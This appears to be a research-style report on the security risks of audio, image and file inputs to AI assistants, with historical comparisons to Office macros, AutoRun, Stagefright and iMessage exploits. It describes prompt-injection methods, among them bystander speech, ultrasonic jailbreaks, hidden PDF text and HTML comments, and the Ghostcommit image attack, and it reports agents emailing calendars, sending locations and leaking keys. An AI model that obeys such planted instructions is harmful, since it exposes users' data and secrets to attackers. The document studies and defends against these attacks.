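An open microphone picks up everyone within range. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a bystander plays malicious instructions while the user is talking. They disguised the instructions in ten ways, mixed them digitally with users' requests, and gave the recordings to 11 models with simulated tools. Many of the instructions began with a phrase imitating a system notice.

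The attack succeeded in 49% of trials on average, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's lower rate partly reflects its weaker ability, since even without an attack it carried out only 42% of users' requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Improving a model's ability to recognize speech and follow instructions can therefore make it more useful to its user but also easier for a bystander to attack.

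Some spoken instructions were disguised successfully without special audio processing. Instructions in a foreign language, which a person nearby might hear but not understand, worked in 72% of trials, while whispered ones worked in 6%. In physical tests with three other models, foreign-language instructions succeeded in 10 of 12 single trials at distances of 2 to 5 meters.

### Commands nobody hears

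Research on inaudible commands began with older voice assistants. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, describe earlier attacks such as DolphinAttack, which needed special ultrasonic equipment, and NUIT, which used ordinary loudspeakers. Both exploit a flaw in microphones. The attacker takes a tone too high for people to hear and uses recorded speech, $m(t)$, to vary its strength. A microphone's output contains a small part proportional to the square of its input, and

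$$\left[(1+m(t))\cos \omega t\right]^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + m(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}m(t)^2 + \text{a tone at twice the frequency}$$

The microphone filters out the high tone, leaving the speech $m(t)$ with some distortion, so the assistant receives a command that people in the room could not hear.

The earlier attacks delivered short commands, but Ling and colleagues corrected for the distortion so that an ordinary loudspeaker could deliver a long jailbreak. They recorded the sound on an iPhone one meter away, transcribed it with a commercial service and gave the transcript to text models. Grok-4 failed to refuse 78% of the requests, and GLM-4-Air up to 94%. Among models that take sound directly, GLM-4-Voice failed to refuse 98% and Qwen-Omni-Turbo 58%. In a listening test, 32 people could not tell whether background sound contained the hidden signal.

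A stranger gains little by jailbreaking the assistant on someone else's phone, since the owner receives the answer. Hidden commands are more dangerous when the assistant can use tools. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a Doubao AI smartphone, inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, although the tests used a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker. One attack made the phone send the user's live location to the attacker.

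### Recordings, broadcasts and calls

An attacker who supplies a recording can prepare it in advance, most simply by adding a sentence. In the study of typed, spoken and on-screen instructions, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B labeled 26% of a set of harmful videos as harmful. The share fell to 8% when the soundtrack included a sentence calling the video safe and telling the model to label it harmless. The person who uploads a video controls its soundtrack, so this attack needs no special access.

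Attackers can also hide an instruction in the waveform. *Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) started with random noise and adjusted it until a model's internal vectors for the sound were close to those for a harmful typed instruction. The resulting audio contains no recognizable words, but a person would notice the noise.

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can alter a recording but does not know what the user will ask about it. They made the changes sound like a room's natural echo. They prepared each 15-second clip using 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 open models, the average success rate by trial was between 79% and 96%, depending on the attacker's goal. The goals included making the model refuse to help and making it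 email the user's calendar entries to the attacker.

SpeechGPT was much more resistant, with attacks succeeding 15% to 42% of the time. It converts sound into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, while the other two models that rely on audio tokens have vocabularies of more than 16,300. This fits Fort's argument that restricting input to tokens limits an attacker's control.

The attacker needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. Clips that worked on local copies also triggered unauthorized tool use in 58% of trials on a Microsoft voice agent and 65% on one from Mistral. The rate was 41% on a second Mistral agent, which shares the local model's audio encoder but has a different language model.

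Longer recordings weaken the attack but don't stop it. Altering 15 seconds of audio succeeded against one small model 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89%. A participant who speaks briefly in a recorded meeting might therefore influence the assistant that summarizes it.

Research on current models has focused on nearby loudspeakers and altered files, so the risk from broadcasts and phone calls is harder to judge. A broadcast could reach many assistants at once, but the attacker could not adjust it to each room. A caller can speak directly to an assistant that answers the phone. Ordinary phone lines carry only a narrow band of frequencies, so they would remove near-ultrasound and might spoil fine waveform changes, but a plainly spoken instruction would get through.

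### What a cascaded system gives up

A cascaded system, which gives the language model only a transcript, is the extreme case of alignment. If the transcription is perfect, spoken and typed prompts reach the language model as identical text, so $d$ is zero and every text jailbreak also works when spoken. Better alignment brings native models closer to this extreme.

The cascade should block most sound-only attacks, apart from those aimed at the speech recognizer. A waveform tuned to a native model's encoder has no effect unless the recognizer turns it into harmful words. Text filters can also check the transcript. However, Ling and colleagues' results show that a cascade does not stop inaudible commands, because the microphone turns them into ordinary speech before the recognizer receives them.

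Transcription also discards information that users may want the assistant to have. Aloufi and colleagues note that transcription removes accent, emotion and speaking style, and passes the recognizer's errors on to the language model. An assistant that reads only the words may miss sarcasm or distress.

Transcription can also remove evidence of an attack, since a plain transcript does not show that a second person spoke. Liu and colleagues' defense relies on this evidence: it separates overlapping voices, checks whether they belong to the same person, and blocks the request if the second voice says something meaningful. This reduced the success rate of foreign-language instructions from 72% to 29%. False alarms were rare in traffic and parks, but the defense blocked 14% of legitimate requests in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. It may also fail against a clone of the user's voice.

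A developer can run this check on the original audio and then give the language model a transcript labeled by speaker. When a second speaker asks for something risky, the assistant can ask the user to confirm it on the screen, so that a bystander can't approve it by speaking.

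## How much do uploaded files add?

Unlike a picture or a recording, an uploaded file can hold many kinds of data, so a single upload button may add several inputs at once. A PDF can contain pictures, reviewers' notes, fillable forms, attached files, scripts, and metadata such as the author's name. It can also have a text layer, the machine-readable words that let people search a page or copy from it. Different code handles each part. An attachment may itself hold several kinds of data, and the pictures may be in several formats, each with its own decoder.

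In the worked example with the damage-effort ratio, document upload had only three parsers. A product that accepts PDFs, spreadsheets and slides could easily have more. Any parser may contain bugs or pass the model something different from what the user sees on the page.

Bugs in the libraries that read uploaded files are easier to measure, because public databases record them. Ruben Boonen, a security specialist at IBM, told Security Intelligence that the libraries for PDFs and images "have had issues". Two recent cases show how serious these bugs can be and how hard it can be to trace them to a particular input.

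### An image decoder inside a video

vLLM is an open-source program for running language models on a server. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists a flaw in how vLLM handled images and video from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it. The flaw has a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10.

An attack would combine two bugs. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message revealed a location in the server's memory. The video software could write past the end of the memory reserved for a picture. Operating systems put programs at random locations to make the second kind of bug hard to exploit, but the leaked location cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from about 4 billion to about eight. With both bugs, an attacker could run commands on the server. Scoring each input separately would not show that the image input made an attack through the video input far more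 practical.

The attacker needed very little access. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, vLLM did not require a login by default. Requiring a key did not prevent the attack either, because one route processed the video before checking the key. Servers running the same version of vLLM were vulnerable to this attack only if their model accepted video, so this case comes unusually close to a direct observation of how much risk one type of input can add.

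The memory error was in FFmpeg, not in vLLM's own code. vLLM decoded video with OpenCV, an image-processing library that came with its own copy of FFmpeg. The faulty part of FFmpeg decodes JPEG2000, a still-image format that video files can also use for their frames. A server could therefore have been exposed to the bug even if its developer had decided not to accept JPEG2000 pictures or its administrator had updated the server's main copy of FFmpeg.

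Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* covers the same flaw in the company's AI products, rates it critical, and lists no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards for ease of use and stability. Fixes take time to spread from an open-source project to the products built on it. NVD first listed the flaw on February 2, 2026, and Red Hat was still adding links to its security advisories on June 29.

### A form inside a PDF

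Apache Tika is an open-source toolkit that extracts text and other content from many file formats. ThaiCERT's *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025) describes it as heavily integrated into search indexing systems. An assistant that turns office documents into text needs the same kind of tool.

In December 2025, The Hacker News, a security news site, reported a Tika flaw with the maximum severity rating of 10. An attacker could exploit it with a specially made XFA form inside a PDF, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*. XFA is based on XML, a language for structured data that lets a document refer to content stored elsewhere. A parser that follows such references can give an attacker access to internal files or services. The attacker doesn't need an account if someone else submits the PDF.

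The entry point was in Tika's PDF module, but the flaw was in tika-core, a shared component. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-66516*, users who updated the PDF module remained vulnerable until they also updated tika-core to version 3.2.2. As with vLLM, the bug was outside the component most obviously connected with the input.

### Comparing the software with the input on and off

A developer can measure the software that a new input adds by running two copies of the product, one with the input on and one with it off. Both copies should process the same ordinary requests. The copy with the input on should also process sample files in every format it accepts, including formats that can appear inside other files. Standard tools can record which libraries each copy loads and which functions it runs. The difference between the two records is the code that the new input exposes to outsiders.

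Comparing lists of installed packages is quicker but can miss most of this. If one installation of vLLM can run both text and video models, the list will be the same for both. FFmpeg may not appear on it because OpenCV bundles it.

The developer then records four things:

- the number of added parsers, including those inside other libraries
- the privileges each parser runs with, and whether it can reach the network, the model's weights or other users' data
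- the severe flaws that people have found in each parser, and how quickly its maintainers fixed them
- the share of each parser's code that automatic tests run, especially fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed files.

The vLLM and Tika cases show what such a record might contain:

| | Video in vLLM | PDFs in Apache Tika |
|---|---|---|
| Code exposed by the input | vLLM's video fetching, OpenCV, FFmpeg | PDF parser, form handling, tika-core |
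| Location of the worst flaw | FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder | tika-core |
| Access needed | A network connection to the server | A way to get a PDF processed |
| Possible result | Attacker runs commands | Attacker reaches internal data |
| Severity rating | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Fixed in | vLLM 0.14.1 | tika-core 3.2.2 |

The Tika flaw has the higher rating, even though running commands on a server usually gives an attacker more than reading data from it. The record should therefore include both the rating and what an attacker could do.

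This method improves on the worked example because the developer observes the parsers instead of assuming how many there are. Another team could repeat the measurement after each release and see whether the amount of exposed code had grown. But the result depends on the sample files. If none of the sample videos contained JPEG2000 frames, the decoder with the flaw would never run, and the developer would probably leave it off the list.

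### Why flaw counts mislead

The public records do not match bugs one to one, so counting records counts some bugs twice. The Tika flaw has two CVE numbers because the first record listed too few of the affected packages. The vLLM record describes two bugs, one of which also has its own number.

A more serious problem is that the number of known flaws depends on how hard people have looked. FFmpeg is widely used, so many attackers and defenders search it for flaws. An obscure parser for an old drawing format may have no known flaws only because nobody has examined it. A developer who chose parsers by their flaw counts might pick the obscure one, which could easily be less secure.

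If two teams search the same parser independently, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 10 flaws and the second finds 8, of which 4 are the same. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its 8 flaws may be about 40% of all the flaws in the parser, which would make 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different flaws between them, so about 6 would remain.

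Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations. For software, the estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy bugs, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance. It is still more informative than a count of known bugs alone. Finding no flaws is stronger evidence of safety if fuzzing has covered 90% of the parser's code than if it has covered 10%. Even full coverage doesn't prove that the code is safe, since a line may work on a million files and fail on the next.

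### What the page shows and what the model receives

Even a bug-free parser can give the model text that the user cannot see. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (James Howard, 2026) describes a small test with two versions of a PDF algebra quiz. The first had five problems and an optional challenge. The second looked identical, but its text layer also contained a sixth problem, a request for the AI to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature and an instruction based on *The Shining*. Claude and OpenAI's Codex each prepared an answer sheet for both versions.

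Both assistants solved the hidden sixth problem and noted that it was not on the printed page. Neither signed anything, repeated the phrase from *The Shining*, or visibly answered the question about its identity. They acted on the text that looked like part of the quiz and ignored the text obviously addressed to an AI.

The test ran each version only once per assistant, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also points to a weakness in filters that look for suspicious commands. A similar attack on the supplier's invoice would add a hidden charge that raises the total. The charge contains no command, so such a filter would have nothing to detect. The quiz answers at least mentioned the extra problem, but an agent that only enters a number in a spreadsheet might not mention the charge.

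Converting a page to text also discards its layout. A crossed-out price can become an ordinary price, and two columns can run together. In the quiz, the text layer reversed the order of two questions, but both assistants answered them in the printed order. They may have used the page's appearance or just followed the question numbers.

Pictures have a similar gap. Resizing can reveal instructions that were invisible at full size, as in the Trail of Bits attack, and a screenshot can contain text too faint for a person to notice. The security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, reported the second problem in Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers, and Willison discusses it in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. The user uploads nothing in that case, because the browser takes the screenshot itself.

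A paired test could measure how much the hidden parts of a file add to the attack surface. Testers would make versions of a file with the same instruction on the visible page, in the text layer, in a note, in the metadata or in a picture, and run each version many times. If the visible version works as often as the others, hiding the instruction doesn't make the model more likely to follow it. Hiding it does make the user less likely to notice, so testers should also measure how often people spot each version.

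### Hidden instructions in real documents and emails

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026) is the first large-scale count of hidden instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and discussion comments for HTML comments, which are notes that GitHub does not display but AI agents receive. These are text posts rather than uploaded files, but in both cases an agent can receive content that a person does not see.

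| | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Contained hidden text aimed at AI | 2,281 |
| Contained an attack | 43 |

About one in 114,000 of the items with hidden text contained an attack. In most of the rest, the text had an innocent use, such as leaving notes for human editors. Of the 2,281 items with text aimed at AI, two thirds were projects' messages to their own agents. Automatic detection was also unreliable. After the researchers removed standard template text, 1,019 items that an AI classifier had labeled as attacks remained. Their manual review confirmed only 32 of these and found 11 attacks that the classifier had labeled as something else.

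The attacks were rare but often well prepared. More than half addressed a specific agent the project used, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's configuration. Nineteen tried to steal passwords, access tokens or other secrets. In one, an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained a hidden instruction for the project's agent to copy its access token to a place where it could leak.

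Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models outside GitHub. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing HTML comments before the model read the text necessarily reduced this to zero, because the model then never received the instructions. This result can't be extended to instructions in visible text or attached pictures, which the search did not cover.

Hidden instructions seem to be much more common where the writer has more to gain. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier studies that found about 13 injections per million web pages but injections in about 1% of resumes. The rate for resumes is more than 600 times GitHub's rate of 16 per million. The studies used different definitions, but those are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference. Job applicants know that software may read their resumes, and they benefit directly if it rates them highly. A developer who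 plans to accept files should therefore consider who will write them, because a hiring system will receive many more hostile documents than a tool for summarizing a company's own reports, even if both use the same PDF parser.

Some phishing emails now target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed. The visible text was meant to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment, while hidden text could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or how often assistants followed the instructions. *Prompt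 Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) mentions similar hidden text, white on a white background, in a US court filing.

### A picture in a code repository

In July 2026, the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack that hides instructions in a PNG image in a code repository (a project's shared collection of files). As Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains, the attacker proposes a change that adds the image and a reference to it in AGENTS.md, a text file of instructions that coding agents read. If the project accepts the change, nothing happens until a developer asks a coding agent for something unrelated. The agent then reads AGENTS.md, follows the reference to the image and obeys the instructions in it.

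Those instructions told the agent to read the project's file of passwords and keys, disguise the contents, and put them into the code it was writing. The attacker could then recover the passwords and keys from the published code. Tools that search code for leaked secrets did not recognize the disguised version, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

The researchers first wrote the whole instruction in plain text, and two AI code reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged it as a severe problem, Cyber Security News reports. When the researchers split the instruction between AGENTS.md and the image, it got past both reviewers.

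The image attack reached a goal that the text attack did not, but the image may not be the cause, because the attack also split the instructions across files. A fair control would split the text version too, with a harmless-looking line in AGENTS.md that refers to a second text file. If the reviewers caught that version, the image itself would be responsible. If they missed it, the weakness would lie in how they check instructions spread over several files.

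The results varied sharply between coding tools, even when the tools used the same model:

| Coding tool | Result with Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|
| Cursor | Leaked the secrets |
| Google's Antigravity | Leaked the secrets |
| Claude Code | Refused |

Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026) reports a 100% leak rate in Cursor and Antigravity, with ten runs for each setting. With so few runs, the true rate could be somewhat lower, but even the 95% lower bound of about 74% is more than enough to make the attack practical. All three tools used the same model, so the difference must come from the surrounding software, such as its standing instructions, its permissions or how it passes pictures to the model. The risk of accepting image files therefore depends on the whole product.

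### Defenses for files

Developers can accept fewer formats, isolate the parsers, convert every file to one plain format, or show users what the model received. These defenses cover different attacks:

| Defense | Bug in a parser | Text hidden in the file | Instructions written in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer formats | Removes the parsers for dropped formats | Removes some hiding places | Helps only if the app drops pictures |
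| Sandboxed parsing | Limits the damage | No effect | No effect |
| Conversion to page images | Moves the risk to the converter | Removes text that leaves no mark on the page | No effect |
| Conversion to plain text | Moves the risk to the converter | May preserve it | Removes them, unless OCR extracts them |
| Showing the user what the model received | No effect | Helps if the user reads it | Helps if the user can see them |

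Dropping a format is the most dependable of these because attackers can't exploit a parser that never runs. The vLLM attack, for instance, did not work on servers without a video model. But restricting file extensions isn't enough, since a permitted video can contain JPEG2000 frames and a permitted PDF can contain an XFA form. The developer should also switch off embedded formats that users rarely need. Summarizing a contract, for example, rarely requires its scripts, attachments or fillable forms.

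Sandboxing suits formats that users do need better. If the decoder had run in a separate process without access to the network, the model or other users' data, the vLLM attacker would have gained control of very little. The same restrictions would have left the Tika attacker few internal files or services to reach. But a sandbox doesn't stop a hidden instruction, because the parser passes the text on correctly and the harm comes later, when the model acts on it.

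Converting a file can remove hidden text, depending on the target format. Turning each page into an image removes notes, metadata and any text that leaves no mark on the page, including pure white text on a white background. The sixth quiz problem would disappear. Nearly white text would survive as faint differences in color, and the InkJect attack shows that some models can read it. Extracting plain text drops the pictures but may keep all of the hidden text.

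A stricter method converts each page to an image and then uses OCR to turn the image back into text. This removes the hidden text layer and most faint or distorted instructions, because only words the OCR software can read on the page get through. A visible instruction in ordinary type still gets through. This method makes document upload a cascaded system, so the model no longer receives charts, photographs or layout. The converter must also run in a sandbox, because it is now the program that opens the hostile file.

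For emails and web text, removing the hidden parts takes less work than converting everything. Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements and invisible characters before content reaches an AI system, and requiring human approval for payments and changes to supplier details. On GitHub, stripping HTML comments would have stopped all 43 attacks in posts, but it would also have removed the messages that some projects' agents leave for each other. Those projects would need another channel for those messages, preferably one that strangers cannot write to.

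For resized pictures, CyberMaterial's *AI Attack Hides Prompts In Images* recommends using resizing methods that do not create the patterns the attack relies on, and asking users to confirm sensitive actions. An app could also show the user the smaller picture the model will receive. That would help when resizing reveals readable words, but not when the words are too faint for a person to see at any size.

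Few users will read the extracted text if they are shown all of it. Software could instead compare the text layer with the words that OCR finds on the page and highlight only what is missing from the page. In the altered quiz, this would have singled out the sixth problem. But many honest files would also be flagged, because they contain picture descriptions for blind readers or because OCR makes mistakes. If hidden text in uploaded files is as rarely malicious as it is on GitHub, users would see many false warnings for each real attack and soon ignore them all. It would be better to remove hidden text by default and warn users only when the assistant is about to do something risky, such as making a payment, based on a file whose visible and extracted text differ.

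## What happened when earlier software took in new kinds of content?

Files from strangers were a security problem long before AI assistants could read them. Since the 1990s, software companies have let documents contain programs, let USB drives start software and let phones open pictures before their owners see them. The companies later restricted all these features, and sometimes they or others counted attacks before and after. These counts are useful evidence of what a restriction can achieve, but weaker evidence of how risky a typical new input is, because people mostly study the features that caused problems.

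### Programs inside Office documents

A macro is a small program stored in a document, for example to fill in a form or reformat a table. Word has supported macros since 1989. The first macro virus to spread widely, Concept, appeared in 1995 and did little except copy itself into other documents. Melissa, in 1999, also emailed itself to the first 50 people in the victim's address book, and the flood of messages led some companies to shut down their mail servers.

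For years, Microsoft restricted Office macros but left users to decide whether to run them. Office has disabled macros by default since the 2003 version, according to Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature*, but attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to turn them on. Office 2016 let administrators block macros in files from the internet, but this setting was off by default, according to Sophos' *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*. In TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative says that in his experience, users will click on any warning.

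Microsoft strengthened Office's defaults in two steps. It announced in October 2021 that it would disable Excel 4.0 macros, an older type, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros, the main type, in files from the internet. Windows labels downloaded files with the Mark of the Web, and Office now blocks macros in files with that label. To remove the label, the user has to open the file's properties and tick a box, which takes more effort than clicking a banner.

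Microsoft began blocking macros from the internet by default in a preview version of Office on April 12, 2022. In July, it withdrew the block after customers complained, then reinstated it after a backlash from security experts, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. The rollout to the main version of Office began on July 27, 2022, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. Some business customers did not get the block until January 2023.

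The email security company Proofpoint found that attack campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022 (*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*). Computer Weekly reports that the number of campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 to just over 21.

Proofpoint's measurements stop a month before Microsoft permanently added the block to the main version of Office, so the block itself probably caused little of this decline. Attackers may have changed methods early because Microsoft had announced its plans. The Excel 4.0 restriction took effect sooner, and NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity agency, judged that attackers were "almost certainly" responding to it. But that restriction did not apply to VBA macros, which also became less common. One busy group can also distort the figures. Excel 4.0 macros surged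 again in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was sending more email.

Attackers turned to other file types. Campaigns using container files (archives and disk images) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same months, and those using shortcuts rose by 1,675%. Containers were useful to attackers because Windows labeled the downloaded container but not the document inside it. A macro document delivered this way avoided the new block, although the user still had to click through the old warning. A container could also hold a shortcut or an ordinary program, which needed no macro.

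Wixey, in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, describes the same shift as seen at the security company Sophos, including attacks that used obscure archive formats such as ARJ and ACE. NCSC Ireland noted that the replacement methods were not new. They had been less common for years because macros worked so well.

These percentages don't show whether attacks fell overall. If $M$ is the number of macro campaigns in October 2021 and $C$ the number of container and shortcut campaigns, the combined total changed by about

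$$1.75\,C - 0.66\,M$$

The combined number of campaigns fell only if there were at least 2.7 times as many macro campaigns as container and shortcut campaigns at the start. Even if it did fall, the number of campaigns doesn't measure how many computers they infected. The restriction clearly made macros less popular, but its effect on total harm is unknown.

### USB drives that started programs

Windows 95 introduced AutoRun, which started a program when the user inserted a disc or, later, a USB drive. By 2011, malware had abused the feature for more than a decade, according to The Register (2011). Schouwenberg (2009), of the security company Kaspersky, reported that this abuse increased hugely only in 2008. Before then, it had come mainly from malware writers in China who targeted online games.

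The wave came roughly 13 years after AutoRun was introduced. AutoRun had changed much less than the media people used with it. Most people rarely wrote to a CD, but they moved USB drives between computers all the time, and an infected computer could write to any drive plugged into it. Schouwenberg compared this to the situation some 15 years earlier, when viruses spread on floppy disks, including new disks infected at the factory.

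Microsoft restricted AutoRun in stages. It announced a safer design for Windows 7 in April 2009 and later that year offered the same change as an optional download for older versions. In February 2011 it began distributing the change through Windows Update. A week later, *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Sean, 2011) reported that the update was still optional on a Windows XP test machine. The update left AutoRun working for CDs and DVDs, and Microsoft provided a tool to reverse the update.

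Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011, infections per scanned computer had fallen 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Windows Vista compared with 2010. The rates began to drop immediately after the update, according to Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade*.

Microsoft counted all infections by types of malware that could spread through AutoRun, however each infection happened. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, explains that nobody could reliably count infections caused by AutoRun itself. Including every route makes the result more convincing than Proofpoint's in one respect. Conficker, for example, could also spread over a network. If infections by other routes had replaced those through AutoRun, Microsoft's count would not have fallen so far. The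 count would still miss attackers who switched to malware that had never used AutoRun.

Other causes, such as better antivirus software, may have contributed to the fall. Windows 7 had the restriction throughout, so any fall there must have had another cause. That would make it a useful control, but Microsoft's announcement gives no figure for it. *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* (Poremba, 2012) reported new trouble with AutoRun malware 18 months later, so the problem had not disappeared.

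Shostack also explains why Microsoft did not call the change a security update. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone break a system's security, but AutoRun worked as its designers intended. Programmers therefore had no flaw to patch and could only decide when the feature should run.

### Stagefright and the attack that never spread

From about 2010, Android phones used a library called Stagefright to process audio and video. In July 2015, the security company Zimperium disclosed several serious flaws that its researcher Joshua Drake had found in the library. An attacker who knew a person's phone number could send a malicious media message, and on some phones the attack worked before the owner opened the message. Avraham, also of Zimperium, estimated that the flaws exposed 950 million phones, or 95% of Android devices.

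Most of the flaws were integer overflows. A 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, and a sum that passes this limit starts again from zero. A program that adds 4,294,967,000 and 1,000 therefore gets 704. If the program reserves 704 bytes of memory and then copies in more data, the excess overwrites the memory that follows. An attacker who controls the numbers in a media file can use this to take over the program.

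The media software also had far more access than a parser needs. *Stagefright Scary Code In The Heart Of Android* (Drake, 2015) lists camera, sound, Bluetooth and internet access among the software's privileges, some of which ordinary apps could not obtain.

Google patched its own code within 48 hours, according to Virus Bulletin's *Stagefright vulnerability leaves 950 million Android devices vulnerable to remote code execution* (2015), but most owners had to wait for a phone maker or carrier to pass on the fix. Zimperium's *Reflecting on Stagefright Patches* (2016) reports that 42.84% of the devices the company tested the following March still had one of the flaws. Google had also closed one route by stopping its Hangouts app from processing media automatically, but attackers could still reach the same code through the web browser.

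The next version of Android made a more lasting change. *Hardening the media stack* (Austin and Vander Stoep, 2016) describes two measures. The first was a check that stops the program when an integer overflows, which turns a possible takeover into a crash and would have prevented most of the reported Stagefright flaws. The second split the media software into separate processes, each with only the permissions it needs, so that code parsing a video could no longer use the camera or the internet.

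The feared mass attacks never came. Almost two years after the disclosure, Android's security director, Adrian Ludwig, told Digital Trends that "we still don't know that anybody's actually affected". Ludwig had a reason to play down the problem, and a careful attacker might have left no trace, but a worm on hundreds of millions of phones would have been hard to miss. Wide exposure and severe flaws therefore do not guarantee mass attacks. It is unclear which defense, if any, prevented them, because Google made several changes at once and a reliable attack on so many different phones may have been difficult to build anyway.

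### Looping GIFs in iMessage

Attacks on a few chosen people are much easier to miss. In 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's iPhone and found an attack that required no tap or click. Its report, *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021), attributed the attack to NSO Group, which sells spyware to governments.

Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, traced the attack to a minor convenience in iMessage that made animated GIFs loop forever instead of playing once. To change the loop setting, the phone made a new copy of any picture whose name ended in ".gif" before it displayed the message. The copying code determined the format from the file's content, not its name. Anyone who knew a phone number could therefore send a file in any of more than 20 image formats, and the phone would open it with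 probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

NSO's file was a PDF disguised as a GIF. It contained a picture in JBIG2, a 1990s format for compressing scanned pages, and Apple's JBIG2 decoder had an integer overflow. The attackers then used more than 70,000 of the decoder's drawing commands to build a simple computer inside it. An inventory that listed "GIF" as the new entry point would have left out nearly all of this exposure, just as a list of accepted formats could have left out the JPEG2000 decoder in vLLM's video software.

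Apple already had an isolated process called BlastDoor for parsing messages, but had left GIF copying outside it. In September 2021 Apple fixed the overflow and, with iOS 15, moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor. It later limited the formats the copying code accepted on phones still running iOS 14.

Two years later, NSO's customers attacked using a different image format. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) describes an attack that arrived as a Wallet pass, the file type Apple uses for tickets and boarding cards. The pass contained a WebP picture with a name ending in ".png". Apple's supposedly secure parser opened the pass even though it lacked required files, while the normal software for displaying passes rejected it.

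In the samples Beer analyzed, the phone parsed the picture inside BlastDoor, and the attackers had written their code to run there. BlastDoor's isolation therefore didn't stop attackers from reaching a flawed parser, although it should limit what they can do next. Crash records from phones attacked in November 2023, two months after Apple's fix, also indicate that the Messages app could open the same kind of picture outside BlastDoor.

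Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for people who expect attacks like these. When it's on, Messages blocks most attachments other than images and stops showing link previews, and the browser disables some complex features. A Wallet pass isn't an image, so Lockdown Mode should stop BLASTPASS before any parser opens the file, and Citizen Lab reported in 2023 that it does. A disguised GIF is harder to block because Lockdown Mode still allows images.

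The overall effect of Lockdown Mode would be hard to measure. People who enable it are more likely than others to be targets and probably more careful, so simply comparing infection rates would mean little. The number of victims of FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS is also unknown. Researchers learned about both attacks because someone examined particular phones.

### Browser features that few websites need

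The cases so far each involve a single feature that attracted attackers or caused alarm. In 2017, Snyder, Taylor and Kanich studied a whole browser, Firefox, in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*. They grouped 1,392 functions that Firefox offers to websites into 74 standards, such as 3D graphics or vibration, and estimated the security risk and benefit of each standard.

To estimate each standard's benefit, the researchers turned the standards off one at a time. Two people independently spent a minute on each of up to 40 websites that used the standard. They tried the same tasks with it on and off and recorded whether they could still complete them. The two agreed about 97% of the time. For more than 60% of the standards, turning the standard off had no noticeable effect.

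To estimate cost, Snyder and colleagues counted security flaws recorded since 2010 and the lines of code that only that standard used. They also counted academic papers that described attacks with it. They found 175 flaws, and some affected more than one standard. These are six of the 74:

| Standard | What it lets a website do | Sites using it, out of 10,000 | Sites that break without it | Past flaws | Share of counted code |
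|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGL | Draw 3D graphics | 852 | Under 1% | 31 | 27.43% |
| Web Workers | Run scripts in the background | 856 | 0% | 16 | 1.63% |
| XMLHttpRequest | Fetch data after the page loads | 7,806 | 32% | 11 | 1.73% |
| CSSOM View | Measure and scroll the page | 4,538 | 0% | 0 | 2.85% |
| DOM Level 2 Core | Edit the page | 8,896 | 89% | 0 | 0.29% |
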